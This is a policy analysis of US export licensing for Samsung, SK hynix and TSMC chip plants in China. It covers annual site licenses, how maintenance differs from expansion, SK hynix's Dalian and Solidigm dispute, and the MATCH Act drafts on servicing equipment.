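Hawkins and Lee reported in early September that US officials were already looking for ways to ease the problem of application volume. Soon afterward, the Commerce Department presented South Korean officials with the idea of a "site license", under which the government would approve exact quantities of restricted equipment, parts and materials for a year at a time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Weighs Annual China Chip Supply Approvals for Samsung, Hynix*. The Tribune's *US proposes new annual approval system for Samsung, SK Hynix* cites a Korean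 business newspaper's view that the plants seemed to have avoided the worst case, a separate approval for every piece of equipment.

News of the licenses came very late, though they may have been granted earlier. On December 30, 2025, one day before VEU status ended, two people familiar with the matter said Washington had granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licenses for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. News of TSMC's license followed a day later. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) quotes the company's statement that controlled items could go to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses".

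TSMC's annual license looks more like VEU status than an ordinary export license, because one permission covers a plant and its suppliers. Unlike VEU status, it expires and comes with limits. According to AsiaOne, the licenses allow suppliers to ship certain equipment and technology up to set quantities.

Toward the end of each year, a fab with such a license must estimate how many replacement machines and spare parts, and how much restricted material, it will use in the next. Many parts wear out at a rate that depends on how many wafers the plant processes, and engineers replace them on a schedule, but breakdowns are harder to plan for.

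Suppose a certain type of pump fails at random, ten times a year on average. A plant that lists exactly ten replacements has about a 42 percent chance of needing more, according to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events. To bring that risk below 5 percent, it must list fifteen. If the plant uses 500 types of part that fail at this rate and lists fifteen of each, it will still run short of about 24 types in an average year. The failure rate and the number of part types are invented, but in general a cautious plant has to request far more parts than it expects to use and will still run short of some.

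BIS has reasons to resist such padding. Surplus parts can keep extra machines running, and any left over at the end of the year become a stockpile in China, which makes the next year's license less of a constraint. An official reviewing a request for fifteen pumps cannot easily tell whether the company wants spares as a precaution or plans to expand the plant.

Demand can also shift after the plant submits its list. NAND makers' revenue, for example, jumped in early 2026. Higher prices probably explain much of that increase, but a plant that responded by running its lines harder would have worn out parts faster than it had forecast in 2025.

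When the United States first suggested annual licenses, South Korean officials and executives worried that a breakdown or repair outside the original license would need a new approval mid-year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government considers annual permits for Samsung and SK hynix*. If a plant had no spare part in its storeroom, the supplier would have to seek permission, since no license exception covers replacement parts for advanced fabs in China. Borrowing the part from a sister plant might not help, because the transfer could also need a license. The plant could get a part with no US connection elsewhere, provided that it fits the machine and the plant's engineers trust it.

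Meanwhile the machine sits idle, which matters less if the plant has spare capacity at the same step. A fast track for emergency repairs would remove much of this risk, and BIS would give up little control, since replacing a broken part with an identical one adds no capacity.

### Talks on 2027

The 2026 licenses expire at the end of December 2026. In early November, SK hynix was still negotiating its 2027 permits, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). The company and the Commerce Department were discussing a 2027 license for equipment to keep the Dalian plant running, separately from SK hynix's disputed request to expand it. The Korea Times reported on December 4 that licenses were still outstanding, referring to those for the expansion.

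News of the previous year's licenses came only at the end of December, so the lack of a 2027 license early in the month does not in itself mean refusal. BIS has also said it intends to keep existing operations supplied. If a license did lapse, the plant could keep running after January 1 on the machines and parts it already had while its suppliers applied and waited for individual licenses.

Plants need to order machines months before delivery, so they have to plan for a year that their licenses do not yet cover. The Korean companies seem willing to take that risk. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even as their access to Western tools became less predictable. They may expect renewal. They may also want to get as much equipment as possible into the plants while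 they can, in which case the short licenses are encouraging purchases that BIS would like to slow.

### How the three forms of permission compare

The table compares three ways BIS has used or considered to authorize shipments to these plants: VEU status as it stood after 2023, an annual license, and the separate license for each shipment that the plants would need without either.

| | VEU status | Annual license | License for each shipment |
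|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suppliers ship as soon as their paperwork with the plant is in order | Fast for listed items within the limits, slow for anything else | Each supplier applies and waits |
| Control before shipment | BIS chooses the sites and types of item, but sets no quantities | BIS chooses the items and quantities for a year | BIS can judge each machine and attach conditions |
| Information for BIS | Mostly reports and records after delivery | A plan for the whole plant in advance | Details of every shipment, spread over many applications |
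| Bargaining power | BIS has to act to end the permission | The permission ends unless BIS renews it | BIS can delay or refuse any application |

BIS may learn less from a thousand applications a year from many suppliers than from a single list, even though licensing each shipment nominally gives it the most control. Officials would have to combine the applications to notice that a plant was ordering twice as many etching machines as it was retiring. With a yearly list, they can see this at a glance. The list is still a forecast, so BIS has to find out what the plant received and installed.

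BIS could probably have obtained such a forecast without ending VEU status. It can revise the terms of a VEU approval at any time, and under Biden the companies already had to meet security requirements and disclose certain information, as Hawkins and Lee note. Requiring an annual equipment plan would have been a modest addition. Better information is therefore a good reason to require yearly lists, but a weaker reason to make the permission expire.

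The expiry date mainly affects bargaining power. Under VEU status, a plant kept its permission unless a majority of the committee voted to remove it, so withdrawing it required the government to take a visible step against an ally's company. An annual license lapses if officials do nothing, so the owner has to ask for a new one every year.

### The case for withdrawal

BIS stressed equal treatment more than its other reasons. The American company most likely to benefit is Micron, which competes with Samsung and SK hynix in memory, as The Standard noted. The change would probably reduce American toolmakers' sales to China. On the day of the announcement, shares in Lam Research fell 4.4 percent, Applied Materials 2.9 percent and KLA 2.8 percent. American companies therefore had opposing interests in the decision, but the press release mentioned only those that compete with the Korean and Taiwanese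 plants.

BIS said in its press release that former VEU participants would need licenses like everyone else. Four months later, BIS gave TSMC a single permission that spared the company's suppliers from applying one by one, and gave Samsung and SK hynix plant-level annual licenses. The annual licenses again put allied-owned plants on easier terms than an ordinary buyer in China, though for shorter periods and with limits.

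A stronger argument for yearly licensing is that it gives officials closer knowledge of shipments. Under the 2023 grants, Samsung could import any number of machines for any generation of NAND, and BIS would see the pattern only afterward. With a yearly list, officials can question an order for forty new machines before it ships. Even if they approve every request, several years of lists would show how a plant normally uses equipment and make an unusual order easier to spot.

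The argument from leverage is harder to assess. In June 2025, when the Commerce Department first raised the possibility of revocation, a White House official said that the United States was "just laying the groundwork" in case its trade truce with China collapsed. The department revoked the status in the same week that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, left a summit with President Trump without a written version of the two countries' tariff deal. The timing does not prove a connection, but it shows that this kind of permission can become part of several negotiations.

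By late 2026, SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had explicitly made a proposed NAND plant in New York conditional on US approval of equipment for Dalian, then dropped the plan when approval did not come. A slowdown in the NAND market also contributed to that decision. Over the same period, Washington was threatening tariffs. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) describes a proposal by the US Trade Representative, published on December 3, to consider additional duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products.

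Using licenses as leverage in this way can weaken the security case for the controls. A factory in New York does not change whether a machine in Dalian would help China's military, and refusing a harmless machine has no security benefit. BIS could argue that the risk is small and that a large enough benefit outweighs it, but it would then need to say how large it thinks the risk is. So far it has publicly defended only its general policy against expansion and upgrades.

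### Sunk investment and memory supply

The companies had made most of their commitments before the controls existed, and they cannot move a cleanroom to Korea, which is why they have so little choice and why a four-month deadline alarmed them. Their past spending does not by itself justify further supplies, since a government can reasonably decide that an investment made in good faith has become a risk.

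Licensing these plants also matters to memory buyers worldwide. In September 2025, RCR Wireless' *US mulls conditional chip approvals for Korean firms* reported that up to 40 percent of Samsung's and SK hynix's NAND and DRAM comes from China. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, an October report from the Korean news site iNews24, says the Xi'an plant makes about 40 percent of Samsung's NAND. That figure is higher than TrendForce's estimate for 2025 and, if correct, would mean that Xi'an and Dalian together make about a fifth of the world's NAND.

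According to the US Trade Representative's notice, two Korean companies, evidently Samsung and SK hynix, hold more than 70 percent of the global DRAM market. If SK hynix accounts for half of that and still makes 35 to 40 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi, the plant supplies about 12 to 14 percent of the world's DRAM. This estimate is rough because it assumes an even split between the two companies and mixes sales with output.

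These percentages measure the plants' output, not how much supply the world would lose if BIS delayed some licenses. A plant that lost its permission would still have its machines, and its output would fall gradually as parts ran out. The chips are also mostly general-purpose memory, so the immediate effect on the HBM used with AI accelerators would be small. TrendForce reported that NAND prices fell across all product lines in November 2026 and forecast that supply would exceed demand in 2027. A disruption at Xi'an or Dalian would therefore do less harm in 2027 than it would have done early in 2026.

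Chinese memory makers could fill part of any gap. Chris Miller, who wrote the chip industry history *Chip War*, warned in August 2025 that the revocation could open the market to them at the Korean companies' expense unless Washington took further steps against YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT. 권 cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that YMTC's share of China's NAND market rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK hynix's from 20 to 17 percent.

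The shift fits Miller's warning but is weak evidence that the revocation caused it. The Korean plants had licenses throughout 2026 and were still upgrading. Their combined loss was only 5.5 percentage points, about half of YMTC's gain, so other suppliers lost share too. YMTC's own growth may explain most of the change.

### How the governments responded

South Korea's government did not publicly attack the decision. Its industry ministry said it had explained to the Commerce Department why stable operation of the plants mattered to the global supply chain, and would keep talking to Washington to limit the harm. Within weeks, those talks produced the site-license proposal. The government's restraint makes sense, since it was also negotiating tariffs and needed the same officials to approve its companies' licenses.

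Taiwan had less at stake. Its economics ministry said that little of TSMC's output comes from Nanjing and that losing VEU status would not hurt the competitiveness of Taiwan's chip industry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Nanjing fab waiver loss no threat to competitiveness* (2025). The ministry cited the Korean cases as evidence that Washington was not singling out Taiwan. Its one concern was that the plant's operations would become less predictable.

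China's commerce ministry said that decades of market forces and company decisions had made the chip industry interdependent across borders, and accused the United States of acting out of self-interest. 凤凰网's *美国犯愁：想要韩企来建厂，得先给涉华业务开绿灯* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, repeated the statement in November 2026 in its coverage of the Dalian dispute. A commentary in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state media outlet, urged Korean companies to resist US pressure and accused Washington of "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost".

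Beijing has an obvious interest in dividing Seoul from Washington. In the Asia Times opinion piece *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) acknowledges this but argues that the complaint has some substance. The United States wants Korean chipmakers to invest in America and cooperate with its controls on China, while its policies impose heavy costs on them.

The argument about trust depends partly on how often the terms change. Samsung and SK hynix have had three different kinds of permission since October 2022, and a company cannot adjust its investments in a memory plant that quickly. Washington could offer more certainty without returning to the 2023 terms, for example by issuing multi-year licenses for upkeep and reviewing new machines annually. BIS would then have to decide which equipment counts as upkeep.

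## Telling maintenance from expansion and upgrade

BIS has said it will license equipment for operating the plants but not for expanding or upgrading them, without defining any of these terms. Officials reviewing a plant's yearly list therefore have to judge what each machine is for, even though the same machine can often serve all three purposes.

Suppose a plant has ten etching machines that each process 20 wafers an hour. They wear out, and the toolmaker now sells only a newer model that processes 25. Replacing one machine raises etching capacity from 200 wafers an hour to 205. Replacing all ten raises it to 250, although the plant still has ten machines. The plant makes more chips only if its other steps can keep up. If deposition can handle only 200 wafers an hour, output won't rise until the plant buys faster deposition machines too.

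BIS could account for the higher speed of new machines by licensing eight of them to replace ten old ones. It would also need to know that the plant had taken the old machines off the line, since a plant that keeps them has expanded. A harder problem is that a newer etcher can usually bore deeper holes. A plant could install it to keep a 128-layer line running and use it two years later to make chips with 236 layers.

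### Four yardsticks

**Floor space** is the area of the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the machines stand. Officials can check it fairly easily because a new building takes years to construct and is hard to hide. But floor space does not reflect what happens inside the building.

**Wafers per month** is the chip industry's usual measure of a plant's size. Officials would have to choose whether to count the wafers a plant actually processes or the number it could process with its installed machines. Memory makers cut production when prices fall, so a limit based on actual output would treat an ordinary recovery in production as an expansion.

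**Process generation** for NAND mainly means the number of layers, which anyone can count by buying a chip and cutting it open. The count doesn't show how many chips the plant makes, and it misses some technical gains. For example, a cell that stores four bits instead of three holds a third more data with no extra layers, and Samsung is preparing four-bit versions of its newest NAND.

**Bits produced** is the total amount of memory that leaves the plant. It reflects every kind of growth, but officials would have to get the figure from the company. It also rises when engineers increase the share of chips that work. If that share goes from 80 to 90 percent, the plant sells 12.5 percent more memory without importing anything.

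As an illustration, take a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month and moves from 128 layers to 236. Assume that the bits on each wafer rise in proportion to the layers:

236 ÷ 128 = 1.84

The fab now makes about 84 percent more memory with the same floor space and number of wafers, so neither measure would reveal the increase. The layer count shows that the process has changed, but only the bit count shows how much output has grown.

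In a real upgrade, storage capacity can rise by more than the layer count. Samsung's ninth-generation (V9) NAND has 286 layers, 21 percent more than the previous generation's 236, but its storage capacity is 50 percent higher, according to 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026), which draws on Korean press reports. Designers also pack cells closer together within each layer, so the 84 percent in the example may well be too low.

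The table applies the four yardsticks to three changes a plant might make.

| Change at the plant | Floor space | Wafers per month | Process generation | Bits produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster machines replace worn-out ones | No change | Rises if that step was limiting output | No change | Rises with wafers |
| Same wafers, 128 to 236 layers | No change | No change | Two generations newer | Up about 84% |
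| Machines of the current generation fill an empty cleanroom | No change in built space, but more space in use | Rises | No change | Rises with wafers |

The right yardstick depends on what BIS wants to prevent. If it wants to reduce the share of the world's memory made in China, it should count bits. If it is more worried about advanced machines and process knowledge being in China at all, layers and machine counts are better guides. The 2025 policy mentions both capacity and technology, so BIS needs at least two yardsticks. Limits on wafers and layers together would cover most cases, and officials could check both without relying on the company's own yield figures.

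### The CHIPS Act limits

The Commerce Department had already worked through this problem under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip plants in the United States and restricts how far recipients can expand in China and other "countries of concern". Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC signed awards in late 2024, so the restrictions cover their Chinese plants until late 2034.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that ran the program, set out the details in a rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). For ten years after the award, neither the recipient nor its corporate group may enter a significant transaction that materially expands chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. The group generally includes companies linked by at least 80 percent ownership. An expansion is material if a new cleanroom, production line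 or other physical space raises capacity by more than 5 percent over the level recorded in the company's agreement with the government.

Capacity here means the number of wafers a fab starts in a year. For a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, the 5 percent limit is 60,000 a year. A company cannot avoid the limit by making several small additions, because they count together.

Existing plants that make older, "legacy" chips are exempt. The memory cutoffs match the October 2022 thresholds, while logic chips must be from the 28nm generation or older. A legacy plant loses the exemption if new space or production lines raise its capacity by 10 percent or more. Beyond that, a company can add legacy capacity only if at least 85 percent of the plant's output, by value, goes into final products used in the country of concern. All of the Korean plants' current chips are too advanced for these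 exemptions.

NIST's draft would also have counted increases from new equipment. Chip companies objected that every fab replaces and improves its machines, which often raises output a little. NIST agreed and tied the limit to physical space, reasoning that cleanroom area indicates a plant's capacity, does not change with ordinary upgrades and is much easier to monitor. The US Department of Commerce said the 5 percent threshold was meant to catch even modest expansions while allowing normal upgrades and efficiency improvements.

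Under this rule, the fab in the example has not expanded. It started the same number of wafers in the same space, so its 84 percent gain in memory does not count against the 5 percent limit. A rise in wafers would not count either if it came only from better machines on existing lines. The rule allows companies to modernize as long as they comply with export controls, so it leaves decisions about newer technology to BIS.

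The license policy is stricter than the subsidy rules because it rules out upgrades and has no published allowance like the 5 percent. It is also less predictable, since a licensed plant has quantity limits for one year and a general statement about what BIS intends to refuse, while a subsidized company has a recorded baseline and ten years of fixed rules. BIS can stop a machine before it ships, while the subsidy rules let the government recover the full subsidy after a company has expanded.

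### Upgrades at Xi'an and Dalian in 2026

The owners of the two NAND plants both spent 2026 upgrading them. If BIS had applied its policy literally, the plants would have stayed at the generation they had reached when their VEU status ended.

SK hynix invested 440.6 billion won in Dalian in 2025, 52 percent more than in 2024, according to TrendForce. That was slightly less than Samsung spent at Xi'an. These are the latest full-year figures and come from the companies' annual business reports, published in March 2026, so the 2026 totals should follow in spring 2027.

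Samsung reportedly began investing in the first half of 2026 to convert X2, its second Xi'an plant, to V9, and planned to order more etching machines by the end of the year for installation in late 2027 (赵 (2026), in *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地*). SK hynix reportedly began investing in equipment for Dalian's second plant in the third quarter of 2026, with about 30,000 wafers a month under discussion.

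Reports differ on how fast Samsung's Xi'an plant is changing. In October, 권 relayed a Reuters report that Samsung aimed to make 5,000 V9 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027. *Samsung may increase its NAND production to meet AI data center demand* (Shaik, 2026) describes a fivefold increase by November 2027, which 凤凰网 puts at from 10,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. The starting points differ, perhaps because one refers to output and the other to installed capacity.

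Samsung told Reuters that the upgrade complied with US export rules and that it was neither expanding production capacity nor building new facilities. The capacity claim could be true if capacity is measured in wafers, but memory output could still rise. If Samsung converted lines that make 40,000 wafers a month from 128 layers to 286 and kept the wafer count flat, those lines would produce about 2.2 times as much memory, based on layer count alone.

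Some Korean press reports make it less certain that the wafer count will stay flat. Samsung is reportedly converting 20 to 30 percent of X2's older 128-layer lines and putting a new plating line in an empty cleanroom there, with the equipment due to arrive around February 2027. Converting that share alone would add 40,000 V9 wafers a month only if the old lines had a capacity of at least 133,000 a month. Yet the whole Xi'an complex will make only about 100,000 a month after the change, according to the same coverage. Either the percentages refer to something else or some of the V9 capacity is new.

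Samsung may need the extra floor space even if it is not processing more wafers. Chips with more layers spend longer in etching and deposition, so a plant that upgrades to them needs more machines to process the same number of wafers. Officials who saw only that Samsung had filled an empty room could not tell whether it was increasing the number of wafers or keeping it steady during an upgrade.

It is also unclear how these upgrades fit the licenses. According to 권, SK hynix is allowed to make chips with up to 240 layers at Dalian, but Nam says the annual licenses exclude equipment for upgrades or expansion. Dalian currently makes 192-layer chips, so moving to 240 would increase the layer count by 25 percent. If both accounts are right, BIS may be treating anything below an agreed ceiling as normal operation. That would be more workable than a freeze, but it differs from what BIS announced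 in 2025.

Samsung's 286 layers would be well above SK hynix's reported ceiling. Samsung may have a higher ceiling, or it may be using machines it imported before the end of 2025, while its VEU status set no limit on layers. Both companies say they are consulting closely with Washington, but Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment US officials had approved. The etching machines planned for late 2027 should make Samsung's position clearer, because any that fall under the EAR will need a license for that year.

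### Dalian's empty cleanroom

SK hynix has asked for much more at Dalian than replacement machines. TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* reports that its second building there, Mod B, was finished in 2023 but never fully equipped because the memory market had slumped. Some machines are in place, but much of the floor is still empty. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to expand production capacity in China* says the second phase could raise local production by 50 percent.

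Dalian is the only plant that makes Solidigm's 192-layer NAND, and Solidigm says it sells every drive it can produce. The plant relies on machines from the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, so SK hynix cannot easily fill the building without US licenses.

SK hynix argues that the licenses should be granted because it would install equipment in an existing cleanroom instead of building a new one. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, rejected this reasoning. At a meeting in late October 2026, he said the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade plants or expand their capacity, according to AsiaOne.

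SK hynix's argument works only if expansion is measured by floor space. The CHIPS rule gives that measure some support, because in it the same department had called cleanroom space a good indicator of capacity. But NIST preferred cleanroom space because ordinary upgrades do not change it, and a plant with a large empty building is an unusual case. The rule's definition of expansion also includes a new production line, which SK hynix would presumably need to install in Mod B.

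The outcome under the CHIPS rule could depend on the baseline capacity recorded in SK hynix's subsidy agreement. If a company was still equipping a plant when it signed, the government could record the plant's planned capacity as the baseline. If it did so for Mod B, filling the building might not count as an expansion. If it recorded only the machines already running, adding 30,000 wafers a month would almost certainly raise capacity by more than 5 percent.

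For the export licenses, Kessler's reading is more natural. An empty cleanroom makes no wafers, so filling it increases what the plant can produce, regardless of when the building went up. SK hynix has a better argument about fairness, since it finished the building in 2023, the same year Washington gave its other plant, in Wuxi, open-ended permission to import equipment. But Dalian did not get that permission, so the company was already taking a risk there.

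A request to increase output would also be separate from a request to use newer technology. BIS could let SK hynix fill Mod B with machines for 192-layer chips and still refuse anything more advanced. SK hynix seems to want both. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company needed to make more chips at Dalian and develop more sophisticated ones, and it may also seek permission to develop NAND with more than 300 layers there.

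### What China required

China, by contrast, had required SK hynix to increase output as a condition of buying Intel's NAND business. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which reviews mergers, approved the purchase in December 2021. SK hynix had to keep increasing its output of PCIe and SATA enterprise drives, which are used in corporate servers and data centers, for five years. It also had to avoid charging unreasonable prices in China and help another company enter the market.

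These conditions did not oblige SK hynix to fill Mod B, because the output requirement applies to finished drives, not to wafers made at Dalian. SK hynix could meet the requirement with denser chips or with NAND from its Korean plants, although Solidigm's own drives depend on Dalian. The five-year period also ends in December 2026, so the requirement is a weak reason to expand the plant now.

### Solidigm's New York plan

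In August 2026, Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, gave the Commerce Department a possible reason to make an exception. Its co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to discuss a NAND factory in the United States. No company had made NAND chips there for years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly playing hardball with Trump admin over 3D NAND fab*. The officials seemed enthusiastic. The company wanted to build two plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, and its total investment could eventually have reached $100 billion.

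By October, Solidigm had made the American factory conditional on licenses for Dalian. It argued that profits from extra production in China would help pay for construction in New York. SK hynix was earning record profits and might have found the money elsewhere, though Nam points out that it also had large investments to make in South Korea.

Company executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, and rewrote the license applications several times with Commerce's help. They also needed the Treasury Department to waive its restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, and Treasury said it would wait for Commerce. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said nothing would go forward "without a green light from the White House".

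Commerce never formally refused the applications. Leaving them undecided kept the machines out of Dalian and kept the New York investment under discussion, but Solidigm could not wait indefinitely. Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where the plants would have been built, said a federal investment tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) also describes the deadline as a source of pressure.

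This was evidently the credit for chip factories, which Congress raised in 2025 to 35 percent of qualifying investment. Projects must begin construction by the end of 2026 to be eligible. If the whole $45 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth almost $16 billion. The credit also carries its own ten-year restriction on expanding in China, starting when the American plant enters service. Solidigm therefore had a strong reason to settle how much it could produce at Dalian before it committed to New York.

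On December 4, 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, and a spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul confirmed it. The spokesperson blamed the Trump administration, saying it "could not clear a path to support this investment". As of that day, the licenses for Dalian's additional equipment had still not been granted, The Korea Times reported.

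The missing licenses were probably the main cause, since Solidigm had said in advance that it would not build without them. One of Reuters' sources said the slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed. Prices for ordinary NAND had been falling since the third quarter as PC and phone makers cut orders. That matters less to Solidigm, which sells mainly to data centers, but Chinese cloud companies had cut orders too, and TrendForce expected a surplus in 2027.

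A surplus in 2027 would not be much of a guide to demand by the time a new factory opened, but it would reduce the profits available to build one. SK hynix had lost another possible source of funding in October, when it suspended plans to list Solidigm on the US stock market. It cited market volatility, and South Korean authorities had raised concerns about the effect on its shareholders. The tax deadline may have influenced the timing, although neither Solidigm nor Hochul's office gave it as a reason.

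Approving the Dalian machines would have set a precedent that Samsung or TSMC could have used to ask for the same exception in return for their own American investments. Refusing them, however, may leave most of Mod B empty and send the investment to another country, since Solidigm says it is still considering sites around the world for a NAND plant.

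## Limiting the servicing of machines already installed

The disputes over Xi'an and Dalian in 2026 were about new machines. Both plants also run on machines that arrived years ago and need regular servicing from the companies that built them. A government that controls this servicing keeps some influence over a machine long after letting it into China. The United States already restricts what American toolmakers may do at advanced Chinese-owned fabs. The MATCH Act, the chip-equipment bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same.

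### What servicing consists of

Servicing starts when engineers install a machine, connect it to gas, power and cooling lines, and adjust it until its results match those of the machines around it. It continues for as long as the machine runs. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition machines, keep full-time staff at fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and swap parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

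A lithography machine prints a circuit in layers and must align each layer with the last to within a few nanometers. Slight changes in temperature or wear in the moving parts upset the alignment, so engineers keep measuring and correcting it. The light usually comes from an excimer laser, which fires deep ultraviolet pulses and gradually uses up its gas and wears out its internal parts. In an etching machine, the plasma erodes the chamber as well as the wafer, and the parts nearest the wafer need regular replacement. A deposition machine coats its own walls with the material it lays down on wafers, and this coating flakes onto the chips unless someone cleans the walls.

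Some of this work needs no visit. Engineers elsewhere can read a machine's logs, find a fault and send new software.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the June draft of the MATCH Act, defines servicing very broadly. The definition covers any servicing of equipment or components, in person or remote. Its examples include:

- installing, calibrating, testing and diagnosing machines;
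- repairing, overhauling, refurbishing and customizing them;
- updating software or firmware;
- training, field services, troubleshooting and technical assistance;
- application support, process adjustments and passing on good maintenance practice.

The three April drafts use the same definition of services, which covers both work that keeps a machine running and work that helps a fab make better chips. Replacing a failed laser restores what the fab had before, while a process adjustment may raise the share of working chips or help the fab move to a new generation. BIS distinguishes between operating and upgrading when it licenses machines for allied-owned fabs, but the drafts' definition does not.

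### How soon machines fail without support

ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think the foreign machines in China's advanced fabs would stop working within a year of losing support. It gives no data for the estimate, and how long a machine would keep running probably depends on the machine and on which part fails.

Suppose a fab has ten identical machines, and five break down in the first year, each because of a different part. The fab can strip one broken machine to repair the other four and have nine running. But if all five have worn out the same part, such as the laser, stripping them doesn't help, and only five machines still run. Parts that every machine uses up are therefore the most effective to withhold. The June draft directs officials to consider several parts likely to fit this description when they decide which equipment to control, including deep ultraviolet light sources,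 optics, the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place and the generators that power plasma.

The United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese start-up making DRAM, on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and production had largely stopped by spring 2019. But Jinhua was still in trial production and lost access to new machines and materials at the same time, so its failure does not show how long an established fab could keep running without American servicing.

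The NAND maker YMTC lost its American service engineers in October 2022, when the new controls took effect, but by the second quarter of 2026 it led China's NAND market, according to Omdia. American toolmakers are strong in the etching and deposition that NAND depends on, so this is good evidence against a general collapse within a year of losing American servicing. It is much weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML could still service its machines at YMTC. YMTC could also turn to Japanese and Chinese toolmakers.

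Much of the expertise would stay in China after a servicing ban. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their China field engineers locally, often through subcontractors, and send specialists from abroad for some jobs. Chinese fabs could hire the local engineers at higher pay, but the engineers would lose access to their former employer's parts, software and experts. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement light sources, and unauthorized copies of parts are common in the industry. Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although China would struggle to make enough of them to replace whole fleets quickly. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines, so a ban would probably do the most damage to lithography.

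### What the rules allow today

US law controls both the materials and the people involved in servicing. The end-use control covers spare parts, software updates and repair manuals bound for an advanced fab in China. The US-person rule covers the work itself, even when an American toolmaker's engineers bring no parts. BIS narrowed this rule in 2023 to exempt people who work for companies headquartered in friendly countries, so ASML can send an American engineer to a Chinese fab.

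A third restriction, in Section 764.2 and General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, forbids anyone, anywhere, to service an item they know was exported illegally. For example, a Dutch engineer who knowingly repaired a smuggled American etching machine would break US law.

License applications to supply parts or services to Chinese-owned advanced fabs face a presumption of denial, while BIS reviews those for allied-owned fabs case by case. ChinaTalk describes American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research as barred from servicing the Chinese-owned fabs. At Xi'an and Wuxi, VEU status covered services as well as goods. BIS has not published the annual licenses that replaced it, and public accounts mostly describe quantities of equipment and parts, so it is unclear how the licenses treat engineers' visits, which are harder to count. The licenses presumably allow ordinary repairs,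 because BIS says it wants the existing plants to keep operating.

According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan have controlled exports of many advanced machines since 2023 but still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including models the companies can no longer sell there. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can therefore keep older equipment running at advanced fabs owned by SMIC or YMTC, while their American competitors cannot. Any American-made spare parts the Dutch and Japanese companies use are still subject to the EAR.

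This difference matters much less at allied-owned fabs, which can get American service under license. But it gives Korean owners a reason to value Dutch and Japanese machines, because their upkeep depends less on US government decisions.

### Four drafts of the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would remove the difference by getting allies to adopt the US controls or, failing that, by extending US jurisdiction to their companies. Its controls have two layers, both of which include servicing. The first covers listed machines and components sent anywhere in China that China cannot make in volume at a comparable standard. The second covers nearly everything sent to certain fabs and Chinese toolmakers, including ordinary parts.

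Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on April 2 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. The bill gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls and required a policy of denying licenses for servicing as well as exports. It named 15 Chinese companies of concern, including YMTC, the DRAM maker CXMT and several toolmakers.

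On April 13, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It kept the 150 days and the policy of denial but put more weight on diplomacy, including "positive incentives" for allies. Before the United States could impose controls on an ally's exports, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm national security.

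Baumgartner's rewritten House bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on April 22. It gave allies 240 days and replaced the policy of denial for exports with a presumption of denial, which allows exceptions. Servicing would still need a license, but the operative sections no longer required officials to refuse one. The substitute also dropped the list of named companies.

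The June 16 amendment, which Baumgartner offered to the annual defense bill, kept the 240 days and the softer treatment of servicing. It shortened the list of equipment that officials must cover and directed them to consult allies when reviewing it.

| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House substitute, April 22 | Defense-bill amendment, June 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
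| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Export licenses | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing licenses | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | License required, policy unclear | License required, policy unclear |
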